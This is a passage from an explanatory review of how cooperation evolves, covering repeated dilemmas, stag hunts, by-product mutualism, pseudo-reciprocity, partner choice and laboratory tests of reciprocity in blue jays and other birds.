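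In several of the conditions, the folk theorem implies that people could have kept up full cooperation and all been better off, but they didn't. Dal Bó and Fréchette conclude that cooperation becomes common only when it is a good choice even for someone very unsure of what the partner will do.

### Are most dilemmas stag hunts?

Demski argues that repetition is so common that we should stop treating the prisoner's dilemma as the standard model of failed cooperation. Most situations that look like prisoner's dilemmas are repeated, and a repeated dilemma, like a stag hunt, has an equilibrium that is good for everyone as well as a bad one. Reputation, enforceable contracts and a good understanding of how the other person thinks have a similar effect.

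Demski adds that, by the folk theorem, the repeated game has many good equilibria, and they favour different people. This makes it like a game in which two friends want to meet at a pub. Alice and Bob prefer different pubs, but both would much rather be together than apart. If both go to Alice's favourite, she gets 20 and he gets 10, and at Bob's favourite the payoffs are reversed. If they go to different pubs, neither gets more than 2. Neither wants to cheat, but they may still fail to meet. Similarly, two partners who each threaten to defect for ever unless they get their preferred terms may end up with permanent defection. On this view, many failures of cooperation happen because people can't agree on terms.

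Cooperation can be an equilibrium when nobody knows which round will be the last, even though people die and every human game therefore has a latest possible round. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a shopkeeper and a customer who know that they can't do business for a thousand years. To reason backwards from a last round, they would each have to know the day on which another meeting becomes too unlikely to matter, and know that the other had worked out the same day.

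A third reader tested the claim on five supposed prisoner's dilemmas taken from Wikipedia: climate negotiations, personal relationships, advertising by rival firms, doping in sport and the nuclear arms race. He judged that all of them fitted the pub game better except advertising, where the law forbids rivals to reach an agreement. He counted doping because sports bodies have to negotiate the rules, but admitted that an individual athlete still faces a prisoner's dilemma, with an authority that punishes defection. Without doping, the count falls to three out of five. The result makes the claim plausible, but five examples chosen and judged by one person can't establish what is true of most dilemmas.

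Repetition doesn't always turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. It creates a cooperative equilibrium only if δ is above a threshold and players can see what their partners did. The students who played for 32 points with a δ of one half were in a repeated game, but they learned to defect much as people do in single dilemmas. Even above the threshold, the game may not be a stag hunt if defectors copy their partners. A stag hunt also has a bad equilibrium that is safe for a player acting alone, and Demski grants that the folk theorem doesn't guarantee one. The risk of cooperating in a repeated dilemma can also be quite small, because a player who uses tit for tat loses only one round before he stops helping a defector.

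The second step describes some real disputes well, such as how much each country should cut its emissions, but it explains the laboratory results less well. The students' payoffs were symmetric, and mutual cooperation was the fairest and most obvious arrangement, so they had little to disagree about. Many still defected, most likely because they weren't confident that their partners would cooperate.

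## Cooperation that pays the cooperator directly

In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, helping benefits the helper only if the partner responds to it. Much of the help in nature benefits the helper without any response, even if the recipient never finds out who helped. This can happen in several ways, which differ in how much the helper gives up and in how the recipient's gain benefits the helper.

### By-product benefits

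In the simplest case, the helper gives up nothing. It acts for its own benefit, and others happen to gain. Mary Jane West-Eberhard drew attention to such benefits in 1975, and Jerram Brown called this by-product mutualism in 1983. *Why mutual helping in most natural systems is neither conflict-free nor based on maximal conflict*, by Bshary, Zuberbühler and van Schaik, gives the example of seals that swim closer together where great white sharks hunt. Each seal does this to lower its own risk, which also lowers the risk to its neighbours. Groupers, which are predatory reef fish, similarly hunt alongside moray eels. Each animal goes where it can catch the most and swallows its prey at once, without sharing, but both do better than they would alone.

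These are harmony games. A seal would move closer to its neighbours even if they gained nothing, just as the rower would row for his own dinner, so no enforcement is needed.

By-product benefits stop when the actor no longer has its own reason to act. A seal in safe water, for example, has no reason to stay close to the others. The benefits can also stop if one animal's effort makes another's unnecessary. If a single lookout is enough to protect a flock, each bird would rather feed while another watches, and the game becomes a snowdrift game. Connor, in *The Benefits of Mutualism* (1995), adds that an individual that at first gains from another without harming it may evolve ways of taking more and become a parasite.

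### Pseudo-reciprocity

An individual that gains from what others do for themselves may benefit from helping them do more of it. Richard Connor named this pseudo-reciprocity in 1986. The helper makes a sacrifice but receives a larger benefit as a by-product of the others' behavior. For example, a plant under attack by caterpillars gives off scents that guide parasitic wasps to them. The wasps lay their eggs in the caterpillars to feed their young, which kills the caterpillars. Similarly, impala make it easier for birds called oxpeckers to get at ticks in awkward places such as the inside of the ear.

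Suppose that helping costs c and raises by p the chance that the recipient will do something worth v to the helper. Helping pays if

pv > c.

The recipient doesn't need to remember the help. A wasp that ignored the caterpillars would gain nothing and lose a place to lay her eggs. Connor therefore says that neither side in pseudo-reciprocity can cheat, though he allows that a recipient might deceive the helper about how much help it needs.

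The arrangement breaks down if the recipient finds a better use for the help, or if outsiders take it. Many flowers are shaped so that only the most reliable pollinators can reach the nectar, which suggests that losses to outsiders are a real danger.

Partners can sometimes turn a prisoner's dilemma into pseudo-reciprocity by changing how they interact. Bshary and colleagues describe James Friedman and Peter Hammerstein's analysis of hamlets, small sea fish that produce both eggs and sperm. Eggs take more resources to make than sperm. If one fish released all its eggs at once, its partner could fertilise them and swim off to find another fish that still had eggs. Instead, hamlets pair up late in the afternoon and take turns releasing small parcels of eggs. A fish that leaves then has little time to find another partner before sunset, and it can gain at most one parcel by leaving. A fish that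 receives a parcel therefore does best by releasing one of its own.

Pseudo-reciprocity is hard to rule out in the field. As *A cryptic role for reciprocal helping in a cooperatively breeding bird* (2025) notes, a biologist can nearly always think of some by-product that a helper might be getting in return, and long-term partners may well gain from both reciprocity and by-products.

### Interdependence

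Sometimes a helper benefits from the recipient's survival in general, and not from any particular thing the recipient does. In 2005 Gilbert Roberts proposed measuring this dependence with a number s, the helper's stake in the recipient. If each unit of fitness that the recipient gains is worth s units to the helper, helping pays when

sb > c.

With a benefit of 3 and a cost of 1, a stake of more than one third is enough. The rule looks like Hamilton's, with s in place of relatedness. Unlike relatedness, which is fixed for any two individuals, a stake can change within days. Bshary and colleagues describe a species of slave-making ant in which several unrelated queens start a nest together. The nest needs workers quickly, and if any queen didn't contribute, all of them would fail, so none has a reason to hold back. Once there are enough workers, the queens no longer need each other, and they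 fight until only one is alive.

Partners' stake in each other can also grow. Bullhorn acacias house and feed ants that defend them. According to Hammerstein and Noë (2016), in *Biological trade and markets*, the trees offer nectar with almost no sucrose, which puts off other ants, and the resident ants have lost the ability to digest sucrose. The trees no longer produce the alkaloids that other acacias use to defend their leaves. Neither partner can now do well without the other, so neither has much to gain from cheating.

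In the donation game, a player whose stake in his partner's payoff is above c/b does better by cooperating whatever the partner does, so the prisoner's dilemma becomes a harmony game. This can change if a second helper adds less than the first. Suppose R is 3, S is 0, T is 5 and P is 1, and each player adds s times the other's payoff to his own. Against a defector, cooperating is worth 5s and defecting 1 + s, so a player should cooperate if s is above one quarter. Against a cooperator, cooperating is worth 3 + 3s and defecting 5, so he should cooperate only if s is above two thirds. When s is between one quarter and two thirds, the game is a snowdrift game.

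A snowdrift game also arises when several companions depend on one individual. Each has a reason to save him, but also a reason to wait and see whether somebody else will.

### How reciprocity creates a stake

A partner who reliably returns favours is worth keeping alive. Barclay (2025), in *Partner choice increases observed reciprocity-based cooperation but decreases unobserved stake-based cooperation*, uses this to connect reciprocity with interdependence. Suppose two players help each other in a repeated donation game, where δ is again the chance of another round. Each is worth (b − c)/(1 − δ) to the other over the rest of the relationship. If one is about to die, fall ill or go bankrupt, the other benefits from a rescue that costs less than that amount. With a benefit of 3, a cost of 1 and a δ of 0.8, the limit is 10, which is ten times the cost of an ordinary favour.

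The rescue would benefit the rescuer even if the partner never learned of it, because the relationship would continue. It is therefore not part of the exchange of favours. Barclay suggests that some friendships may deepen this way, from trading favours at the start to caring so much that neither friend keeps count.

Barclay and Pleasant tested the idea in experiments where people played a prisoner's dilemma and could then help their partner anonymously. People helped a cooperative partner more often when the help kept that partner in the experiment than when it only raised the partner's earnings. They made no such distinction for defectors or for people they hadn't played with. They were also less willing to keep a partner in the experiment if a good replacement was available.

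Barclay's model explains the last result. Let a be the cost of helping, Δ the amount by which help raises the partner's chance of staying available, and f the chance of finding an equally good replacement. Help that nobody sees pays if

(1 − f) × Δ × (b − c)/(1 − δ) > a.

If Δ is 0.1 and the other numbers are as before, unseen help is worth up to 1 when no replacement exists, but only 0.5 when there is an even chance of finding one. If others can see the help and everyone treats a refusal as a defection, helping is worth up to 9 without a replacement. This rises to 9.5 with an even chance of one, because the possible replacement is among those watching.

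When partners are easy to replace, people therefore help more in public and less in private. The increase in public helping appears only if the chance that observers hold a refusal against someone is greater than the share of the danger that the help would remove (one half here). Barclay warns that a society in which everyone can easily change partners may have a superficial kind of cooperation, where people help in order to be seen helping, then drop a partner who gets into serious trouble.

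The argument can't explain how reciprocity begins, because partners have no stake in each other until they are already exchanging favours. It does show that some relationships fit a repeated dilemma at first and a mutualistic model later, so a friend's unrepaid sacrifice is poor evidence against either model.

### Tasks that need a minimum number of people

Many joint tasks fail completely unless enough individuals take part. *Evolutionary dynamics of collective action in N-person stag hunt dilemmas* (Pacheco, Santos and colleagues, 2009) gives the example of lionesses in Etosha National Park in Namibia. Two lionesses attack a herd from either side and drive it towards one or two others lying in wait. The method doesn't work with two lionesses, works with three, and works better with four.

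This example shows how a threshold affects incentives. Five hunters form a party at random from a large population. If at least three hunt, all five get meat worth 10, including any who stayed behind. Anyone who hunts loses 2, whether or not the hunt succeeds.

A hunter's effort changes the result only if exactly two of the other four are hunting. With fewer than two, the hunt fails even if he joins, and with more than two it succeeds without him. If a share x of the population is willing to hunt, the chance that exactly two of the other four do so is 6x²(1 − x)². Joining therefore pays if

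10 × 6x²(1 − x)² > 2,

which is true when x lies between about 24 and 76 per cent.

| Share willing to hunt | Chance that exactly two of the other four hunt | Average gain from joining | Chance that a party succeeds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 5% | −1.5 | 1% |
| 24% | 20% | 0 | 9% |
| 50% | 38% | +1.75 | 50% |
| 76% | 20% | 0 | 91% |
| 90% | 5% | −1.5 | 99% |

If fewer than 24 per cent are willing at the start, those who hunt usually waste their effort, and hunting dies out. If more are willing, hunting spreads until about 76 per cent take part. Beyond that, a hunter's help is so rarely decisive that he does better to free-ride by eating without hunting. The lower point works like the threshold in a stag hunt, and the upper one like the stable mixture in a snowdrift game. A population in this position first has to get enough people to trust each other, and then has to put up with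 some who don't contribute.

Free-riding lowers the average payoff to about 7.5 when 76 per cent hunt, compared with 8 if everyone hunted. The average would rise to 8.8 if exactly three went each time and the job rotated. The loss therefore comes from poor coordination as well as idleness, because some parties have five hunters and others have two.

The number of hunters required determines which problem is more serious. If all five must hunt, free-riding is impossible, and hunting spreads only if more than about 67 per cent of the population is willing. If one is enough, hunting never dies out, but only about 33 per cent of the population ends up willing to hunt. If three are needed, a hunter's effort is decisive at most 37.5 per cent of the time, so hunting dies out if the cost is above 3.75.

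In the model of Pacheco and colleagues, the catch grows with the number of hunters. If an extra hunter's share of the meat he adds is worth less than his effort, there can again be a tipping point and a stable mixture of hunters and free-riders. If it is worth more, a hunter no longer gains by free-riding once the hunt is succeeding, and only the tipping point remains. They also found that cooperation fails in a population so small that everyone belongs to the same group. A hunter then provides each of his competitors with as much meat as he gets himself, but only he bears the effort of his hunting, so those who don't hunt always do better than he does.

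Even two people have to agree on how much each will contribute. *How does inequality affect cooperation and coordination?*, from the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, describes a laboratory game in which two students had to reach a threshold with their combined contributions, and each would have preferred the other to contribute more. Most pairs learned to reach it. Students with equal resources quickly settled on equal contributions, but those with unequal resources took longer and sometimes missed the threshold. Equal shares seem to help people agree because they are an obvious solution, which pairs with unequal resources lack.

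### Committed cooperators and people who manage alone

A population stuck below the tipping point might escape if some members, whom modellers call zealots, always cooperated. In simulations of a two-player stag hunt, *Critical mass effect in evolutionary games triggered by zealots* (2019) found that cooperation among everyone else jumped from almost none to universal once zealots made up about 15 per cent of the population. Zealots made little difference in the prisoner's dilemma, where defection still gives the highest payoff.

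Threshold tasks also have a free-riding problem, so zealots have mixed effects there. *Zealots lower coordination barriers but undermine cooperation in multiplayer games* (Dong, Guo and colleagues, 2026) added zealots to the many-player stag hunt. A minority of them made it easier for cooperation to start but lowered the level at which it settled. In very large populations, they could also make full cooperation or a stable mixture possible where neither was possible without them. In smaller populations, they either had little effect or increased cooperation.

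Zealots can have both effects in the five-hunter example. Suppose 10 per cent of the population always hunts. Hunting then spreads if more than 16 per cent of the rest are willing, instead of 24, but willingness among them levels off at 73 per cent instead of 76. If more than 24 per cent of the population always hunts, hunting can't die out. The population as a whole still settles at 76 per cent, so in this version the zealots' extra effort only replaces other people's. *Modeling Decision-Making with Will for Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (2026) reports the same result for the snowdrift game, where ordinary players reduce their efforts by just enough to keep total cooperation unchanged. Zealots are therefore most useful before cooperation is established.

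People can often avoid a joint task by solving the problem for themselves. Someone worried about climate change, for instance, may move to a safer place instead of helping to reduce emissions. *Hinderance of cooperation by individual solutions* (Takesue, 2025) adds this choice to a two-player game in which solving the problem is worth b. A cooperator gives up c if the partner also cooperates and 2c otherwise. A defector gives up nothing and gets b only if the partner cooperates. A player who chooses the individual solution gives up an amount between c and 2c and gets b whatever the partner does.

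For example, let b be 1.9, c be 1 and the cost of the individual solution be 1.5. Two cooperators get 0.9 each, a lone cooperator loses 0.1, a defector who free-rides on a cooperator gets 1.9, and an individual solver always gets 0.4. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if the only strategies are cooperating and defecting, and a stag hunt with a threshold of one half if they are cooperating and solving the problem individually. In the stag hunt, the individual solution corresponds to hunting hare.

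With all three choices and random pairing, the only stable outcome is that everyone solves the problem alone, which gives each person less than half of what they would get if everyone cooperated. Defectors can invade a population of cooperators, and individual solvers can invade a population of defectors, who get nothing from one another. But neither cooperators nor defectors can invade a population of individual solvers, because a lone cooperator gets −0.1 and a lone defector gets 0, while the individual solvers get 0.4.

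When Takesue placed players on a grid where they met only their neighbours, cooperation survived in some cases but never exceeded 23 per cent with a benefit of 1.9. Other payoffs could produce full cooperation, but this often collapsed when players occasionally changed strategy at random, even at a rate of one in a hundred million. Free-riding and safe alternatives thus reduce cooperation more together than either does alone. With defectors present, the stag hunt no longer has a stable cooperative outcome.

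### Choosing partners

Most of these results depend on people meeting at random and staying with whoever they meet. In the early 1990s, Ronald Noë and Peter Hammerstein proposed that biologists instead view many cooperating animals and plants as traders in a market. Each trader offers something, such as food, protection or grooming, and can switch partners. The terms of trade then depend on supply and demand as well as on how two partners treat each other.

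When groupers and moray eels hunt together, which animal makes the effort to start the hunt varies with how plentiful partners are. At one study site, Bshary and colleagues report, groupers usually sought out the eels. In places with more partners, groupers rarely did so and instead joined eels that were already on the move.

Hammerstein and Noë argue that, because animals have no courts to enforce a contract, each side must benefit from keeping to it. For example, the Hawaiian bobtail squid feeds luminous bacteria in an organ on its underside, and their light hides its outline from predators below. The squid expels 90 to 95 per cent of the bacteria every day and gets rid of any that stay dark, so a bacterium that saved energy by not glowing would be expelled.

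Someone who leaves a bad partner is responding to past behaviour, so partner choice is not a purely mutualistic mechanism. But unlike punishment, leaving is usually in a person's immediate interest, so a threat to leave is easy to believe.

Leimar and McNamara point out that the freedom to leave can also help cheats, who can exploit one partner after another. A field experiment failed to confirm the economic prediction that cleaner fish, which eat parasites off other fish, provide worse service when demand for it is higher.

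Brian Skyrms and the mathematician Robin Pemantle modelled how people might learn whom to meet. At first everyone is equally likely to visit anyone else. After each visit, the visitor becomes more likely to return to the same person, in proportion to what the visit was worth. In a stag hunt, a stag hunter gains nothing from visiting a hare hunter, so the visit doesn't make a return more likely. Stag hunters soon visit only each other, without anyone having to plan this or recognise types in advance. They can then do well even if they are a small minority.

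If people can also copy whoever is most successful, the result depends on whether they change partners or behaviour faster. Stag hunters find each other and prosper if people change partners faster, and others start to copy them, but if people change behaviour faster, most stag hunters give up before they have found each other. The 75 per cent threshold calculated earlier therefore applies only when people meet at random.

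### When players can leave a repeated dilemma

In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the freedom to leave lets a defector escape retaliation. Graser, Fujiwara-Greve and colleagues (2025), in *Repeated games with partner choice*, studied players who could end a partnership after any round and who knew nothing about a new partner's past. In this setting, a population in which everyone cooperates from the first round can't last, because a newcomer could get the highest payoff in every round by defecting against each partner and then leaving.

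Cooperators can protect themselves by starting each partnership with one or more rounds of mutual defection, so that players lose by repeatedly starting again. In one such strategy, a player defects in the first round, cooperates afterwards and leaves anyone who defects after the first round. If everyone plays this way, a player who cheats gains c but has to go through another unproductive first round if his partnership would otherwise have continued. The strategy is therefore an equilibrium only if δ(b − c) is at least c. With a benefit of 3 and a cost of 1, δ has to be at least one half, compared with one third for trigger players who can't leave. At a δ of 0.8, a partnership lasts five rounds on average, so the unproductive first round uses up a fifth of the possible gain.

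Graser and colleagues found that players cooperated more, on average, when they could leave. They simulated populations of 100 players with and without this option, varying δ from 0.01 to 0.95 and the benefit from one to six times the cost. Cooperation was at least as common with the option for every combination, and 42 per cent higher on average, though the exact figure depends on the range of values they chose.

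Two things account for most of the increase. Cooperators stay with each other and leave defectors, so the players looking for a new partner are mostly defectors, who end up paired with one another. This makes it harder for defectors to take over. Populations also escape universal defection sooner. Players who defect and then leave do no worse among defectors than those who defect and stay, so they can become common by chance. Once they are common, a player has an advantage if he stays after the first round and cooperates when his partner has stayed too. This can happen even when δ is low.

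The model shows that freedom to leave can increase cooperation even without reputations. Barclay's result limits this finding because Graser and colleagues measured cooperation that partners can see. When partners are easy to replace, that kind of cooperation increases, but help that nobody sees decreases.

### Outside options and fair shares

The freedom to choose partners also affects how people divide what they produce. Nicolas Baumard, Jean-Baptiste André and Dan Sperber argue that this freedom favoured a sense of fairness in humans, including a preference for shares in proportion to contributions. As Lin and Bates (2022) summarise the reasoning in *Free to choose*, people lose their partners if they take too much and miss better offers elsewhere if they accept too little.

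To see why shares should be proportional to contributions, suppose that nobody can hunt alone. Two skilled hunters catch 16 units of food a day, two unskilled hunters catch 8, and a mixed pair catches 12. If the mixed pair split the catch equally, each would get 6. But the skilled hunter could get 8 by joining another skilled hunter, so he will leave unless he gets at least that much. This leaves 4 for the unskilled hunter, the same as he could get with another unskilled hunter. The pair will stay together only if they divide the catch 8 to 4, in proportion to what each contributes.

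This result assumes that both hunters can easily find other partners, since a skilled hunter who can't will have to accept less. It also assumes that the pair catches no more than the sum of what each could get elsewhere. If a mixed pair caught 14 because their skills complemented each other, the skilled hunter would need at least 8 and the other at least 4, leaving 2 to bargain over. The more partners gain by working with each other rather than with anyone else, the wider the range of splits both would accept.

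Partner choice can also increase inequality. Barclay cites an experiment by Stallen and colleagues in which productive people paired up with each other, leaving the less productive to share the little they had. Even then, the division within each pair may be proportionally fair.

Baumard, André and Sperber expect the same process to favour punishment in proportion to the offence, and help that requires little sacrifice compared with the good it does. Lin and Bates looked for these attitudes in two studies with a total of 902 people. They wrote 41 statements, such as "Those who have contributed more should receive more", and kept the 15 that best measured four attitudes: the three in the theory and a wish to choose one's own partners. People who held one of these attitudes tended to hold the others, and the attitudes were distinct from compassion. People who scored higher preferred proportional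 division in imagined hunts and gave less support to redistribution by the state.

The studies show that these attitudes form a recognisable group, at least among the mostly white participants whom Lin and Bates recruited online. But the studies are weak evidence about where the attitudes came from, because someone who agrees that those who contribute more should receive more will naturally divide an imaginary catch that way, wherever the opinion came from. A stronger test would compare societies where people can easily change partners with societies where they can't.

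### How much conflict remains

Critics of mutualistic models can reply that partners can still have conflicts when both benefit. They may both gain from a hunt, for example, but disagree about who should take the dangerous position and who gets the best meat. Bshary and colleagues accept this and build their account around it. They argue that most mutual help involves an intermediate amount of conflict, where individuals would give some help even if nobody could control anyone else's behaviour, but less than would be best for both.

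They reach this conclusion from both directions. Suppose first that two animals benefit each other purely as a by-product. Some partners will be more useful than others, so an animal benefits from choosing its partners. Once animals choose, being chosen becomes an advantage, and an animal may start to give up something to attract partners. It then has an investment to protect, while its partner has a reason to take the investment and give little in return, so their interests now conflict where they did not before.

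Animals in a repeated prisoner's dilemma usually live in stable groups, where they also need each other for defence or for raising young. Each therefore has a stake in the other, and some help benefits the helper even if it is never returned. The standard model leaves this out because it assumes that each animal has an independent future once the game ends. Including the stake turns the dilemma into a snowdrift game, as in the example with a stake between one quarter and two thirds. This reduces the conflict but does not remove it.

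Both arguments are verbal, and some of their steps have little evidence. Groupers choose better collaborators, and they vary in how they share the effort of starting a hunt, but nobody has seen one make a sacrifice just to keep a partner. In every successful hunt observed, the fish that made the catch stopped collaborating at once, though staying on might have made it more welcome next time. The second argument is more secure because it requires only that companions have some stake in each other, as long-lived social animals often do.

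Bshary and colleagues also note that partner choice and interdependence tend to exclude each other. Animals that can change partners freely have more to disagree about, but they can settle it by leaving. The interests of animals that can't change partners are closer, but a partner who does less than its share is hard to correct. As with the rowers, the animals' behaviour alone doesn't show which game they are playing. Two animals that take turns helping may be in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a repeated snowdrift game, or a game like that of the two friends choosing a pub.

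## What the models predict, and tests in animals

The same behaviour can fit several games, so biologists have to see how animals respond when something changes, such as when a partner stops helping or the reward comes later. The models predict different responses, at least for unrelated partners who meet at random.

| | One-shot dilemma | Repeated dilemma | Mutualistic model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
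| **Partner defects** | No response, because the two never meet again | Help less, or leave | Keep helping if the direct gain remains; stop if the task needs both |
| **Future meetings** | Make no difference | Must be likely enough | Not needed if the gain is immediate; a helper with a stake needs the partner to survive |
| **Reward comes later** | Makes no difference, because defection pays at once | Cooperation falls if the animal gives later rewards little weight | Little effect on immediate gains, but pseudo-reciprocity suffers |
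| **Payoffs change** | Defection continues until cooperating pays more within a single round | Cooperation becomes easier to sustain as R rises or T falls | Helping stops when it no longer pays the helper directly |

The first row is hard to use because an animal that stops helping after its partner defects may be doing so for either of two reasons. It may be retaliating, as in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, or it may be playing a stag hunt and expect the partner to desert again, which would waste its own effort. A better test is to make the partner unhelpful while leaving the helper's direct gain unchanged. If the animal keeps helping, the direct gain was enough. If it stops, it was probably helping for the sake of the partner's response.

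### Why the payoffs are hard to measure

A biologist who sees two animals help each other every time can learn at most what each gets from mutual cooperation. That payoff was 3 in all four basic games compared earlier. The games differed only in T and P, the payoffs an animal gets only by defecting. Even if some animals defect, the biologist still has to convert missed meals and risks of injury into a common unit, ideally the number of offspring over a lifetime.

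Small fish often swim out in pairs to inspect a predator. In 1987 Manfred Milinski interpreted this as reciprocity, because a fish went closer only if its partner swam beside it. David Stephens and colleagues replied in 1997 that a fish would move in the same way if it tended to approach predators and stay near companions. Carter (2014) points out in *The Reciprocity Controversy* that fish also prefer particular partners for these inspections, which the two tendencies alone can't explain. But even if the fish respond to each other, they may not be in a prisoner's dilemma. If the worst outcome is that neither fish inspects the predator, a fish should lead even when its partner hangs back, which makes it a snowdrift game. A fish can also choose how close to go and how fast, so it has many more than two moves.

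Animals doing the same thing together may even be playing different games. When strangers invade a pride's territory, a lion can lead the defence or hang back. Carter notes that a male may lose all his offspring if a rival takes over, so leading alone is better for him than letting the defence fail. A female would probably lose only some of hers, so she may do better to hang back if the others do. The male would then be in a snowdrift game and the female in something closer to a prisoner's dilemma.

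In 1997 Mike Mesterton-Gibbons and Lee Dugatkin argued that biologists had oversimplified the distinction between mutualism and reciprocity in some respects and overcomplicated it in others. According to a Florida State University account of their project, they first set aside behaviour that kin selection or group selection might explain, which left cases such as food sharing in ravens and defence in lions. They then asked whether the animals keep track of favours with particular individuals, or whether each animal's own interest happens to coincide with everyone else's. They said that without a model to tell these possibilities apart, virtually every supposed case of reciprocity could equally well be mutualism.

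The University of Maryland's teaching notes, *Reciprocal Altruism*, distinguish reciprocity from mutualism by the delay between giving help and benefiting from it, which gives the partner a chance to cheat. But pseudo-reciprocity can involve a delay too. Mesterton-Gibbons and Dugatkin, who also tried to clarify the role of time, considered pseudo-reciprocity an unnecessary category. That is reasonable if the only question is whether animals track who has helped them, since a pseudo-reciprocal helper doesn't need to. The category is still useful for predicting how delay affects help, because a pseudo-reciprocal helper has to wait for its reward, while an animal with an immediate by-product benefit doesn't.

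### Blue jays playing for food

Experimenters can avoid the problem of measuring payoffs by setting them. Stephens and his colleagues did this with pairs of captive blue jays. Each bird chose between two options, and the number of food pellets it received depended on both birds' choices. In the first of these studies, in 1995, Clements and Stephens found that jays did not cooperate in a repeated prisoner's dilemma but readily cooperated in a mutualistic game with no temptation to cheat.

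In *The economic basis of cooperation*, Stevens and Stephens (2004) varied the payoffs more systematically. Two jays faced each other through a transparent partition, and each controlled a sliding table with three food bins. If a jay hopped to its "cooperate" perch, its table delivered the food in the first two bins to its partner and the food in the third to the jay itself. If it hopped to its "defect" perch, it got the food in the first bin, and the rest fell into a container that neither bird could reach. The experimenters could create different games by changing the number of pellets in each bin.

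The experiment used four pairs of jays. Before each test, a pair played a harmony game, in which a jay got three pellets for cooperating and none for defecting. The pair kept playing it until both birds cooperated in at least 75 per cent of trials for three days in a row. The test game then lasted 1,700 trials, or about 11 days. If each jay had chosen at random, both would have cooperated in 25 per cent of trials.

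| Test game | R | S | T | P | Both cooperated, all trials | Both cooperated, last third |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cooperation only transfers food | 2 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 16% | 6% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 23% | 5% |
| Cooperation costs nothing | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 57% | 54% |

In the first game, two players who both cooperate get no more than two who both defect, so even a player who cares about the future has no reason to cooperate. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player gets one more pellet if both cooperate than if both defect, which should make cooperation possible when the game is repeated. The jays ended up defecting about equally often in both games, so they seem to have treated each trial as a separate game.

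The third game is less informative about mutualism, because a jay's choice had no effect on its own meal in that trial. Stevens and Stephens suggest that the jays may have rewarded each other's cooperation, or that a payoff of nothing may have driven them away from defection. Bautista and Martín (2018) report, in *Learning and reciprocity in coal tits playing the Prisoner's Dilemma game*, that jays cooperated only 36.4 per cent of the time in an earlier game where the payoffs were 5 and 1 instead of 3 and 0. This suggests that the jays cooperated at least partly to avoid trials with no food.

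The jays cooperated more often after a partner had cooperated, but in the prisoner's dilemma they mostly repeated their own last move. A jay that had just cooperated while its partner defected cooperated again 67 per cent of the time, and one that had just defected against a cooperator switched to cooperation only 23 per cent of the time. Under tit for tat, these figures would have been 0 and 100 per cent.

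### What happens when the jays have to wait

Animals may defect so often because they give very little weight to food they will get later. Stephens, McLinn and Stevens (2002), in *Discounting and Reciprocity in an Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested this by changing both when the jays could eat and how their partners behaved. They put 16 jays in pairs. One bird in each pair, the "stooge", had learned to hop to whichever perch was lit, so the computer could make it either always defect or play tit for tat. The other jay chose freely, getting 4 pellets for mutual cooperation, 0 for cooperating alone, 6 for defecting alone and 2 for mutual defection. The stooge got 2 pellets whatever happened.

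Suppose the stooge is playing tit for tat and the jay defects once. The jay gets 6 pellets immediately instead of 4. The stooge then copies the defection, so when the jay goes back to cooperating, it gets nothing instead of 4. Defecting is worthwhile if the jay values food in the next play less than half as much as food now. Earlier experiments had suggested that a one-second delay can reduce the value of food to an animal by as much as half, and the plays here were at least five seconds apart.

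To reduce the effect of delay, the experimenters grouped the plays into sets of four. In half the conditions, pellets fell into a transparent box that opened only at the end of the set, so the jay could see its winnings but couldn't eat them. Cooperating with tit for tat throughout a set brought 16 pellets. Defecting throughout brought 12, even if the stooge began by cooperating. Because the jay had to wait until the end of the set in either case, defecting no longer brought food sooner. Some temptation remained, because a jay that defected only on the fourth play would get 18 pellets and not face retaliation until the next set, nearly six minutes later.

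The jays first played a game that rewarded cooperation, until they were cooperating at least 80 per cent of the time. Each jay then played about 1,000 free trials of the prisoner's dilemma per condition. When the stooge always defected, cooperation fell towards zero, whether or not the food accumulated. When the stooge played tit for tat and the food accumulated, cooperation stayed high, and all eight jays were still cooperating well above zero at the end. When the stooge played tit for tat but food came after every play, three jays kept cooperating and the other five increasingly defected.

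The next table shows how often the jays cooperated after each outcome when the stooge played tit for tat.

| Outcome of the last play | Food held for four plays | Food after every play | What tit for tat would do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both cooperated | 76% | 69% | 100% |
| Only the jay cooperated | 59% | 50% | 0% |
| Only the jay defected | 64% | 38% | 100% |
| Both defected | 39% | 23% | 0% |

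Holding back the food had the greatest effect on how readily a jay returned to cooperation after defecting. The jays were much more forgiving than tit for tat, cooperating at least half the time after the stooge defected.

These results fit the repeated dilemma better than the earlier ones did, because cooperation lasted reliably only when the partner reciprocated and the reward for defecting didn't come first. They show that jays can sustain cooperation in a real prisoner's dilemma. But the evidence that the two conditions work together is modest, because it comes from eight birds, and Stephens and colleagues admit that they needed special arrangements to produce cooperation. A jay in the wild has no box to stop it eating the food it wins, and its partner may not reciprocate so reliably.

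Other birds have also done badly at such games. Green, Price and Hamburger, in *Prisoner's Dilemma and the Pigeon*, found that pigeons generally defected against a computer, whether it played tit for tat or chose at random. Bautista and Martín tried an easier game with six coal tits. A computer played tit for tat, and the bird got three pellets if the computer cooperated and one if it defected, whatever the bird did on that turn. Defecting therefore never brought an immediate gain, and steady cooperation earned three times as much as steady defection. The tits still defected 58 per cent of the time, compared with 48 per cent when the choice made no difference.

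Temptation can't explain this result, because a tit's choice affected only its next meal, 20 minutes later. The birds may never have learned the connection. So when animals fail to cooperate in the laboratory, they may not understand the game, or they may prefer to cheat.

### Is reciprocity rare outside humans?

Many biologists concluded from results like these that reciprocity is rare or absent in other animals. In a 2009 review, Tim Clutton-Brock argued that no one had shown, for any supposed case of reciprocity, that helping reduced the animal's net fitness at the time. Stevens and Hauser (2004) objected that field studies left it unclear what the animals lost and gained, and that reciprocal events between unrelated animals were rare. In Science News' *Trust That Bird?*, Stephens adds that in many wild examples no partner benefits unless all act together, which resembles a stag hunt.

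Carter replies that reciprocity looks rare because biologists have narrowed its meaning. Trivers used the idea broadly, and Axelrod and Hamilton thought it might apply even to microbes. Later researchers looked for tit for tat in a prisoner's dilemma, and many assumed that reciprocity required sophisticated reasoning. They also concentrated on quick exchanges between two partners, so they could miss favours that friends return much later or animals that leave a bad partner for a better one. Carter prefers to call help reciprocal whenever an animal adjusts its help to what it gets, or expects to get, in return.

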